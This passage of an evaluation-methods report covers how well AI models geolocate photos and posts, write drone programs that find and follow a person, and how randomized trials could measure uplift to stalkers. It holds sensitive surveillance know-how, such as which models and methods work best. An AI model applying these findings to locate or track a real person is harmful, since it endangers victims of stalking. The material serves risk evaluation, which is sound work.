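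Twenty photos are too few to rank models with similar scores, and DoxBench ranked these model families differently. In that test, GPT-5 placed 17.4 per cent of photos within 564 metres of where they were taken, compared with 12.1 per cent for o4-mini. The two results do not contradict each other, because the photos, settings and scoring all differed. Still, the newest model may not be the most dangerous at a particular task.

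OpenAI also removed o4-mini-high from its menu when it released GPT-5, so users lost access to the model that had done better. Older open-weight models stay available, so evaluators should keep testing them after newer ones appear.

### Anthropic's tests with photos and posts

Anthropic published its evaluations in September 2026, alongside a report on actual misuse of its models. For the photo test, it used geotagged Flickr photos from every continent, removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and gave the models no tools. Photos from after the models' training gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers.

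The other main test used tweets from 2010. Anthropic gave models a restricted search tool and one week of tweets from each of 1,697 anonymised users, and asked them to find each user's home. It defined "home" as the centre of the small area from which the user had sent the most tweets.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
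| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Kimi K3's median error on photos was ten times that of Mythos Preview, but it placed about 70 per cent as many photos within 1 km of the correct location. On posts, their errors differed by only 6 km, and GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, matched Sonnet 5. The gap is therefore smaller for a stalker than the median error on photos suggests. Anthropic competes with the developers of these open models and uses the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in chips, so independent replication would be valuable. Anthropic's post also reports simulated tests of weapons development, in which Kimi K3 generally trailed the leading Claude models.

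A median error of 20 km on posts usually means finding the right metropolitan area, not the home. At least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8 per cent, within 1 km. Of these, 95 had mentioned something like a street or a university hall, and 17 had revealed their location through local events, transport, slang or similar clues. Anthropic thinks the other 23 were mostly lucky guesses, and without them the share falls to 6.6 per cent. Even that overstates what an attacker could achieve, because it counts users located by any of the six models, and an attacker wouldn't know which model to believe.

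Anthropic checked for memorisation by giving models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and no model did better than always guessing New York. The chart published with the results, Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation*, counts a refusal as a miss at every distance, which avoids the problem with GPT-4o's median in DoxBench. Anthropic suspects that unrestricted search would improve the results, but people in 2010 may have written more freely about where they were than people do now.

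A third test asked models to link accounts belonging to the same person across several platforms, using 200 sets of invented posts. Kimi K3 roughly matched the best models on the easy and medium sets but fell behind on the hard ones, where the fictional users were more careful. A typical set contained 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess one. Anthropic didn't have analysts do the task, so the comparison covers only speed, not accuracy.

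### Whether the best models beat experts

No humans had guessed the locations of Anthropic's photos either, so Anthropic used results from GeoGuessr matches instead. Players in the top division had a median error of 151 km, those in the next division 174 km, and those in the much weaker Gold division 1,714 km. Based on this comparison, Anthropic describes the leading models as approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos.

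The players could turn and move around in Street View, while the models had one still Flickr photo. Anthropic points out that this gave the players more information. But Flickr users tend to photograph notable things, whereas Street View is full of ordinary roads, and Grainge and colleagues found that models did far better on Flickr photos than on street views. The first difference favors the players and the second favors the models, and it is unclear which is larger.

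Experts are still slightly better than models at locating the same places. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world championship finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to missing by 207 km, compared with 70 km for the better of the two finalists in each round. Opus 4.8 did better when it could look around but not move, with a score equivalent to about 110 km. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Using the better of two human guesses also raises the human score. The paper didn't test the Mythos models, which might have matched the finalists.

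Experts and models scored closer together in *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a test with 500 Street View scenes. Three expert players named the right country in 90, 97 and 97 per cent of their scenes, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 91 per cent. Four open-weight models small enough to run on a good home computer scored between 58 and 69 per cent. One of the experts, 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, told Georgia Tech (2026) that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models.

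Naming the country wouldn't help a stalker much, but the study also found a weakness that matters at any geographic scale. The models often supported even correct guesses with details that weren't in the picture, whereas the experts could point to details that a novice could check, such as the shape of a road sign. A user who can't tell a sound explanation from an invented one will waste time on wrong places.

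### Whether beating a human counts as uplift

None of these tests measures uplift directly, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own. They compare a model with a person, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing the same person with and without the model. The two comparisons give similar results when the user copies the model's answer. DoxBench is therefore suggestive evidence of uplift, since its crowd workers could search the web and the best model's rate of precise locations was still about 14 percentage points higher. But people doing small paid tasks have little reason to persist with a difficult photo, while someone obsessed with a former partner may spend weeks on it.

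The human score, and therefore whether a model beats it, also depends on what help people get. In *An Analysis of Human-centered Geolocation* (2017), 153 people averaged about 12 per cent accuracy at identifying where photos were taken. Four others who could consult labelled example photos averaged 21 per cent. Four people are too few for a firm estimate, but a higher score with examples isn't surprising.

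Bellingcat's June 2025 trial is the more relevant comparison for somebody who would otherwise use an image search engine, and it implies that most models of the time added little. The best models have improved since then, but none of the later tests included Google Lens. Giving models web search doesn't reliably help either. Mao and colleagues found that it improved the championship scores of 7 out of 13 models. One of the others, Gemini 3.5 Flash, used its steps on searching and scored zero in every round.

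An attacker with access to an expert may gain speed more than accuracy from AI. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared AI geolocation to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, "just the same job done quicker" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But an abusive ex-partner without access to an expert could gain a lot from a model that only matches an expert's performance. Talreja and colleagues suggest that a person and a model working together may do better than either alone, which testing only the model would not show.

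Speed matters more when there are more victims. Somebody looking for one person can spend a weekend reading, so cutting the work to 11 minutes may not change the outcome. It could make a big difference to an organisation that wants to sort through thousands of protesters.

The attacker's prior knowledge matters just as much. An ex-partner who already knows which city the victim moved to gains nothing from a guess that is off by 20 km. For a useful test of this case, researchers could tell every participant the city, give half of them an open model as well as their usual search tools, and count how many in each group get within a street or two. The closest existing design is *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), which had people locate images with either ordinary or AI-based search and studied how they turned visual clues into queries.

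## Testing a whole locate-and-follow task

To find a person in a building and follow them, software has to get a map, work out its own position on it, plan a route to the right room, recognise the person and then keep up when they move. A model can do well on a separate test of each skill and still fail at the whole task, because component tests usually supply clean inputs. For example, a route planner may be tested with a correct map, but in a real building it has to use a map made by another program, including any errors in it.

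Testing only the complete task also hides partial progress. A model that lacks one necessary skill fails every time, as does a model that lacks all of them, so the score stays at zero until the model gains the last missing skill, then jumps. Evaluators can anticipate the jump by testing sub-tasks that are each necessary for the full task and together probably sufficient.

Andon Labs took this approach in Drone-Bench, the benchmark behind Project Pilot. Its five sub-tasks are Reconstruct (making the map), Localize, Navigate, Detect and Follow. Which of these are necessary depends on the method, though Anthropic describes all five that way. Someone looking for a colleague in an unfamiliar building starts walking and learns the layout on the way, rather than mapping the whole floor first. Similarly, a model that fails Reconstruct might manage the whole task using another method, so one failed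 sub-task is only moderate evidence that a model can't do the whole task.

### Project Pilot and Drone-Bench

Andon Labs' staff set the pass mark for each sub-task by writing a program for it with the help of coding agents. They then combined the programs and showed that a real drone could use them to find and follow a participant in an office. A model passes a sub-task if its own program does at least as well as the staff's. Anthropic describes the staff who wrote these programs as AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and says the programs represent neither what people can do without AI nor the best that people and AI can do together.

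The reference included AI because few software engineers now work without it. That makes sense for judging whether a model can replace such a team, but it is less helpful for measuring uplift, because some of the reference's performance already came from AI.

Andon Labs reproduced the five sub-tasks in simulation so it could run them many times. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model, Claude Fable 5, came from Anthropic, which advised on the benchmark but had no access to it.

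Newer models generally did better. Fable 5 matched the reference on four sub-tasks in at least one of ten runs, but on only three when Andon Labs averaged the runs. The best score on Reconstruct was only about 47 per cent of the reference.

Andon Labs then tried Fable 5's programs on the real drone. The programs detected and followed the person noticeably better than the reference programs did. But mistakes in the map caused errors in the drone's position and route, and it flew into a wall at a spot the program treated as a doorway. The drone could not get from room to room on its own.

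Averaging the sub-task scores would have hidden this problem. Four scores of 100 per cent and one of 47 per cent average 89 per cent, which suggests a system that nearly works. The lowest score was a much better guide to what happened in the office.

Anthropic called reconstruction the missing piece and predicted that success at the whole task would suddenly become possible once a model could do it. About two months later, in September 2026, *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the benchmark, beating the AI-assisted human reference on all five sub-tasks. This result is consistent with *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), which describes a jump in spatial reasoning and notes that OpenAI promoted Astra with its 3D models of a house,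 a circuit board and a car transmission.

If passing all the sub-tasks is enough to do the whole task, Astra should be able to do it. Fable 5's flight is some evidence for this, since the drone failed at the point expected from the sub-task scores. But that flight tested one model in one office, and five passes in simulation only predict how a real flight would go. An evaluator relying on the result would want to know how often Astra passes each sub-task, and to see a drone complete the route.

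### Best runs and average runs

Fable 5 matched the reference on four sub-tasks or three, depending on how one summarises the same ten runs. A best-run score can be high even when a model usually fails. If a model succeeds in 20 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

*1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89 per cent*

The table gives the same calculation for other success rates and for three runs.

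| Success rate per run | At least one success in 3 runs | At least one success in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | Over 99% |

The best-run score rises with the number of runs, even if the model doesn't change. An evaluator who compares the best of a new model's ten runs with the best of an old model's three will therefore make the new model look better than it is. Estimating a model's true success rate from the result is also difficult. If the model succeeds once in ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

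The formula assumes that every run has the same independent chance of success. That may be wrong if failures share a cause. For example, a program that can't recognise glass doors will fail every run that involves one, however many times the run is repeated. A model may also pass each of four sub-tasks in a different attempt without ever producing a set of programs that passes all four together.

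The best run is more relevant when an attacker can easily retry, recognise a success and keep what worked, as in searching recorded video and much software development. The average is more relevant when each failure has consequences for the attacker. A drone that crashes or follows a stranger may alert the victim, and the attacker may not get another chance.

Writing a program and then flying a drone with it involves both situations, so evaluators should repeat each step separately. Suppose a model writes ten programs and the evaluator flies each one ten times. If one program succeeds in nine of its flights and the others never succeed, the average success rate is 9 per cent. The average is the same if nine of the programs succeed once each. But an attacker who could test the programs would find one that works 90 per cent of the time in the first case, and no dependable program in the second.

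Best runs are also useful as an early warning of average performance. Anthropic found that best runs were about six months ahead of the averages, since Fable 5's average performance in July roughly matched the best runs of earlier models at the start of 2026. This lag comes from one benchmark during a period of fast progress and could easily change. Reporting the best run, the average and the number of runs lets readers use the figure that fits the attacker they have in mind.

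### Other drone benchmarks

In Drone-Bench, a model writes a program that controls the drone. An unrelated benchmark with almost the same name, made by an aerospace engineer in early 2026, also tests programming. It has four drone-control tasks: getting an unfamiliar system to respond as intended, estimating position and speed from patchy sensor readings, flying to a set point, and training another model to steer from pictures. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude models rose from about 20 to 60 per cent in three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on all four tasks, but the engineer judged that models could not yet design a complete control system from scratch.

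That benchmark doesn't involve finding or following anyone. The picture task was also unusually easy, with clear arrows in the images, and each model attempted it only once because of the cost. A single attempt is weak evidence of reliability, since a model with a 20 per cent success rate could still pass.

In other benchmarks, the model steers a drone, choosing a move after each new picture from its camera. Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, describe MissionBench, a set of 120 simulated missions such as reading a car's number plate or dropping a package beside a tent. They designed it because tests of isolated skills can't show whether errors compound over a mission. In their main comparison, they tested 22 models on 30 of the missions and averaged three attempts at each mission.

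The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 34.8 per cent of the missions, compared with 84.4 per cent for people. A robotics version of Gemini completed 32.2 per cent. Gemma 4 31B, which has open weights, completed 26.7 per cent, well ahead of several closed models from larger families. Even these figures may overstate the models' ability, because the target was already partly visible at the start of each mission. The project's web page, *MissionBench*, shows three typical failures. Some drones stopped before reaching or confirming the target, some got close but faced the wrong way, and some moved back and forth until time ran out.

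*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates moving targets from still ones. Its benchmark, DroneCATS, comes from the drone team at NAVER Cloud, part of a South Korean technology company. A model has to reach a named target and declare that it has arrived. The table shows the simulation results for five of the ten models.

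| Model | Still target, in view from the start | Moving target, out of view at first | All runs | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.5% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 65% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.5% | 40% | 46.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open weights) | 60% | 27.5% | 39.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open weights) | 32.5% | 5% | 21.2% | 1.4 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was much better than GPT-5 at reaching still targets but worse at finding and following moving ones, which Park and colleagues attribute to its slower responses. But speed alone isn't enough, since the two Qwen models were at least as fast as GPT-5 and did far worse on moving targets.

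The scoring rule also affects the results. Qwen3.5-9B got close enough to the target in 63 per cent of runs but succeeded in only 21 per cent, mostly because it failed to declare its arrival. The lower figure is the relevant one for a drone that operates alone. The higher one is closer to what a human operator could achieve with the model, since a person watching the video could have seen that the drone had arrived. A model can also succeed with one correct declaration even if it made wrong ones earlier. In a test of following a particular person, evaluators should count those errors, because each could mean that the drone has stopped at a stranger.

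DroneCATS also shows how much an open-weight model can change after release. One small model never succeeded as downloaded, but after Park and colleagues trained it further on examples of drone flight, it succeeded in 31 per cent of simulated runs and outperformed the leading closed models on a real drone. An evaluator who tests only the downloaded version could conclude that such a model is harmless, when further training could make it harmful within weeks.

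*FlySearch*, an older benchmark (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could find objects such as a fire or a particular vehicle in simulated outdoor scenes. On the easier city scenes, untrained people succeeded 67 per cent of the time and the best model 42 per cent. On harder scenes, which required a systematic search over many steps, people succeeded 61 per cent of the time and the best model 6.5 per cent. The models could often recognise the object and move towards it, but they couldn't keep up a sensible search.

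These scores are weak evidence about current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FlySearch* page, part of a database of benchmark results, lists ten models with Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top, so it doesn't update the comparison.

### Why writing a program works better than steering

Models have done better at writing control programs than at steering drones move by move. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had some success on all four of the aerospace engineer's programming tasks but completed only 3.3 per cent of MissionBench missions when it had to steer. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

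One difference is speed. While a model takes 3.5 seconds to choose its next move, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 5 metres, which in an office is enough to go through a door and out of sight. Andon Labs found the same problem when its models gave a drone single commands. A finished program can react many times a second because the language model does its work before take-off.

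A model that writes a program can also fix its mistakes before the program flies the drone. In one Drone-Bench run, Fable 5 built a rough copy of the environment it expected and tried its program there first. According to Anthropic, the copy differed from the real environment but still exposed some simple bugs. A model that steers the drone directly has to choose each move during flight, and a bad choice may take the target out of view.

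Some results from DroneCATS support separating slow reasoning from fast control. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in half of the tests when it had to steer four drones at once, but in 93 per cent when it instead gave instructions to four faster models. All nine models that Park and colleagues tested without extra training did better this way. An evaluator who tests a model in only one arrangement could therefore badly underestimate what it can do in another.

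A program can deal only with situations its author prepared for. When Fable 5's map showed a doorway where the office had a wall, the drone followed the map. A model monitoring the camera images might have detected the wall.

Models are also getting better at steering. Williams reports that Astra can direct robot arms precisely and was briefly the top-rated model on a robotics benchmark, ahead of specialised systems. But it still pauses for seconds between movements, and it is too large to run on board a robot. Its accuracy seems to have improved faster than its speed. For now, evaluators measuring whether a model can follow a moving person should test models that write programs as well as models that steer, and they shouldn't take much reassurance from a poor steering score.

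### What is missing for an uplift claim

Drone-Bench measures what an AI agent can do by itself. To measure uplift, evaluators would need novices to attempt the same task with and without the agent, a comparison closer to Anthropic's earlier Project Fetch with a robot dog. The reference can't replace the group without the agent, because AI experts produced it with help from coding agents.

Drone-Bench also has no score for a person flying the drone by hand in the office, which is the most obvious alternative for an attacker. If an ordinary hobby pilot can find and follow the participant on the first afternoon, a model that passes all five sub-tasks adds little for an attacker who is willing to fly. It could still help someone who can't fly, or an organisation that wants to watch more people than it has pilots for.

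The results also do not isolate the effect of open perception models. All 15 models in the July tests were closed, and part of their task was to find and adapt existing software. Each score therefore reflects both the agent's skill and the quality of the tools it chose. To separate the two, an evaluator could first change only the perception models the agent may use, then change only the agent. The agents tested should include one with open weights.

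The setting was also easier than most real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the drone flew slowly, that the tests used one office floor plan and a limited number of people, and that nobody tested it outdoors in a large crowd. A faster drone has less time to correct an error, and a face detector has far more chances to pick the wrong person in a crowd of thousands than in an office with a handful of people. People taking part in a test also have no reason to run, hide or shut a door.

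Testing on one floor plan doesn't show whether a program would work anywhere else. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a better design, in which models practise each of ten household and industrial tasks five times with a simulated robot and keep only the notes and code they wrote. The evaluators then score them in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Drone-Bench could do the same by letting a model practise in one building and testing it in several others.

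There is some evidence from other buildings, but only for the mapping step. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page describes another Andon Labs test, in which agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. The chart's scores run from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect plan. A good result would suggest that a model can work out indoor layouts beyond one office. But the test scores the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes, and a plan can get all of those right and still be too imprecise to fly by.

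### Whether to publish such benchmarks

A benchmark of how well models follow people could help those it is meant to warn about. An attacker can use published scores to choose a model and see which step is likely to fail. Developers can also work to raise their scores, and a company or country that finds itself behind may start working on an ability it had ignored.

Releasing the test itself goes further, because a simulator that scores every attempt can also be used to train models. In FlySearch, Pardyl and colleagues trained a small open-weight model in the benchmark's forest, and its success rate there rose from 6 to 57 per cent. They warn that this may reflect overfitting, meaning that the model learned that forest and not the general skill. But its success rate in the city also rose, from 1.5 to 27 per cent, although it still failed every one of the harder searches. MissionBench's developers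 have set aside 80 of their 120 missions for future training. They want better drones for work such as inspection and rescue, but anyone else who trained on the missions would get the same improvement.

The main reply is that withholding the results would be worse. Anyone with access to a model can find out whether it writes working drone software, so secrecy would mostly leave governments, developers and potential victims uninformed. Anthropic makes a similar case for measuring the ability early, before the pressure to remove human oversight grows. The algorithms for each sub-task were also already known.

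The timing of Astra's success alone doesn't show that publishing Drone-Bench set off a race. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after Anthropic published its results, and the model was also much better at modelling objects in 3D and controlling robot arms. A general improvement in spatial reasoning explains these gains and the Drone-Bench result at least as well as an effort to pass one surveillance test.

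The argument for publishing results is stronger than the argument for publishing the tests. A score helps policymakers see that something has changed, but it is of limited use to an attacker who could try the latest model. A ready-made simulator gives an attacker a place to practice and automatic feedback, which they would otherwise have to build themselves. The aerospace engineer kept the code of the other programming benchmark private for this reason, and so that future models could not train on the answers. DroneCATS, by contrast, is planned for full public release.

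Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders found the mistake in JRDB's scoring code because they could read it, and nobody outside Andon Labs can check a private benchmark that way. One compromise would be to publish the scores, scoring rules, number of runs and test conditions, and let a government institute or another independent evaluator rerun the private tasks.

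## Running a controlled trial with human participants

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to some participants at random, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better programmers or more determined. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and these differences shrink as the groups grow.

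No one seems to have published a controlled trial with human participants on locating or following people. The closest examples are a small robotics experiment at Anthropic and several larger trials in biology. Their lessons apply to the example question about an abusive ex-partner, in which novices search 50 hours of staged footage for a consenting volunteer.

### Participants and groups

Researchers can't recruit stalkers, so they recruit people with similar skills and resources. In their interview study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that these stand-ins have different motives and constraints from real attackers. Paying participants for success can partly replace the missing motive, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

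Eligibility rules should set an upper limit on participants' skill and sometimes a lower one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set both limits in a study of whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers, from the AI developer Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527. In the search trial, the upper limit excludes anyone who has ever written a program. Researchers should also measure participants' experience with AI beforehand and balance the groups on it, because 20 hours may be too short for someone who has never used an agent to get much out of one.

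The trial needs at least three groups: one with existing tools, one that also has the open perception models, and one that has those models and an open-weight AI agent. For example, 20, 25 and 45 per cent of participants in the respective groups might succeed.

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception models against existing tools | 5 points | The models' effect on people who must get them working themselves |
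| Models plus agent against models alone | 20 points | What the agent adds for people who already have the models |
| Models plus agent against existing tools | 25 points | The total gain from both |

Crediting the new perception models with 5 points and the agent with 20 could be wrong, because the agent might have done almost as well with last year's models, or it might have been useless without the new ones. A fourth group, with the agent and last year's models, would distinguish these cases.

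### A harmless task

The trial task has to require the same skills as the harmful task without hurting anybody. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a routine procedure with bacteria. It recommends that a task be safe, difficult without AI, representative of what the attacker would do, divisible into stages, and possible to score objectively, in that order of importance.

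To keep the search trial safe, researchers should use staged footage, volunteers who have agreed to let strangers look for them, and laptops that stay in the building. Participants shouldn't use live cameras or real social media accounts, because they would be practising on people who never agreed to take part.

The right level of difficulty for the task is harder to judge. The Los Alamos researchers want a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since that leaves the most room to detect uplift. However, an evaluator who tries several tasks and keeps the one with the widest gap between groups will exaggerate the effect. It seems better to choose a task that matches the attacker, then run a pilot to check that some people in the control group succeed and many don't.

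Dividing the task into stages makes a trial more informative when few participants finish the whole task. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few people in either group finished the core sequence, but the group with language models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Researchers can also give anyone who fails a stage a correct starting point for the next one, so every participant attempts every stage.

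The materials researchers give participants can remove the uplift from AI. In one test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, both groups received the scientific paper that explained the method. Novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58 per cent, although AI helped on the other seven sets of tasks. Everyone in the search trial receives the footage, so the result would apply only to attackers who can obtain footage.

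### Tools and time

Keeping the control group to its permitted tools takes effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI, that participants can use AI tools after hours, and that people who know each other may share what they learn. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported using AI occasionally. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

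Hosted models can also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing far more requests, although its name was the same. With open weights, researchers can use the same copy throughout and give it to anyone who wants to repeat the trial.

Trials have given participants anything from a day to eight weeks. A longer trial is closer to the case of an ex-partner who persists for months, but it costs more and gives participants more time to cheat. Recording everyone's best answer at regular intervals would be an inexpensive improvement. When *LLM Novice Uplift* did this, the scores of novices with AI kept rising on most benchmarks, while the scores of those without it hardly changed. A trial that had stopped early would have found a smaller effect. In the search trial, recording answers after 5, 10 and 20 hours would give three estimates of uplift from a single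 trial.

### Scoring and registration

The main outcome of the search trial is the share of participants who meet the specimen question's pass mark. Researchers should also record false matches, confidence and time. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they were completely confident in an answer. An equally overconfident attacker could act on a false match and harm a stranger.

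Average completion time is misleading if it includes only the participants who succeed. An agent that helps weaker participants finish in the last hour could raise its group's average, which would make the agent appear to slow people down. Counting everyone who fails as having used the full 20 hours avoids this.

Participants will know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. It also makes their opinions a poor substitute for measurement. During Hong and colleagues' trial, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped, while people who had them became less convinced that they did. The scorers don't need to know which participants had AI. Hong and colleagues had couriers collect samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples before anyone tested them. In the search trial, a program can compare each participant's marks with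 the correct answers.

Before collecting data, researchers should register a public plan that states the main outcome, the analysis and how dropouts will be counted. Hong and colleagues' results for growing cells show why the dropout rule matters. When they counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of the control group (p = 0.059). When they left those people out, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent (p = 0.025). With the usual cut-off of 0.05, a researcher who chose the rule after seeing the data could have reported either a significant or a non-significant result.

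The trial plan should also specify how large an effect must be to matter. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant increase of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. But the people who revised plans had a second day to work on them, and no group spent a second day without the model, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time.

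It also helps to register predictions. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of Hong and colleagues' control group and 27 per cent of the group with models to finish the core sequence. Both figures were far too high. Without the predictions on record, readers might have thought the result obvious. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

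### Ethics review and publication

An ethics board should approve the trial before recruitment starts, as boards did for the Los Alamos and Hong et al. laboratory trials. A search trial needs consent from the participants, from the volunteers they look for, and from anyone else who appears in the footage. The volunteers should be able to withdraw and have their pictures deleted. Researchers should turn away anyone with a history of stalking, because the trial would give them 20 hours of practice at finding people.

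*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends offering the control group access to the AI after the trial, out of fairness. That makes sense for a trial of a teaching aid, but in this study it would mean showing more people how to search for somebody. Paying the control group extra would be a better way to treat them fairly.

The same guidelines call for researchers to publish their data, prompts and code so that others can check the analysis. Some of this material would be dangerous to publish, because successful participants' code could be a ready-made search tool. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the risks and authorise publication. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving different audiences different levels of detail. For the search trial, researchers could publish the success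 rates, the rules and the list of models tested, but withhold participants' code, their conversations with the agent, and which combinations of models worked best. As with private benchmarks, a government institute could check the withheld material.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is the closest robotics example of such a trial. In August 2025, it randomly split eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and its own skills. Over one day, each team tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own program, and finally without human control.

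The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot's camera and lidar sensor. The team without Claude believed some incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest way to connect. But it was faster at working out where the robot was and at writing a program to steer it, although that program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

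Two teams are far too few to separate Claude's effect from differences between the teams. If one team was better, random assignment had a 50 per cent chance of giving it Claude. The participants were also Anthropic staff who used Claude every day. As Anthropic acknowledges, people less familiar with AI would probably have shown a smaller gap, because novices need time to learn to use it and wouldn't miss it if they lost it.

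The organisers also gave the team without Claude a hint about connecting to the robot. This probably reduced the measured uplift, because the team might otherwise have lost more time or completed fewer tasks. Nobody can tell whether the hint outweighed the effect of using experienced staff. The result is encouraging evidence that AI helps non-specialists program an unfamiliar robot, but neither the one-task gap nor the halved time is a reliable estimate of how much it helps.

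The target in Project Fetch was a beach ball, which is a safe stand-in for a person but doesn't move on its own, and nobody had to pick it out from similar balls. The study therefore tested the engineering needed for a locate-and-follow task much better than it tested recognition or pursuit.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. Opus 4.7 finished the four shared tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude. It also completed a fifth task that only that team had managed. Opus 4.1, the model available during the first phase, had failed to do the work alone, getting stuck on connecting to the robot.

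Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. People using a controller could nudge the ball back because they saw it drift and corrected their next move. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the robot to fetch by itself, so the equipment was capable of the task.

### How many participants a trial needs

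Suppose that 20 per cent of people succeed with existing tools and 40 per cent with the new ones. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. They also usually test at the 5 per cent level, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is then:

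*n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With success rates of 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so each group needs about 82 people and three groups need 246.

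| Success without the model | Success with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 20% | 30% | 294 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |

In the specimen question, a gain of 10 percentage points is enough to change the evaluators' advice. If 20 per cent of the control group succeed, a trial with three groups would need 882 participants to detect that gain. At $25 an hour for 20 hours each, their pay alone would come to $441,000.

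Misjudging the control group's success rate can leave a trial too small to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The actual rates were 5 to 7 per cent, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot large enough to estimate the control group's success rate would have exposed the problem.

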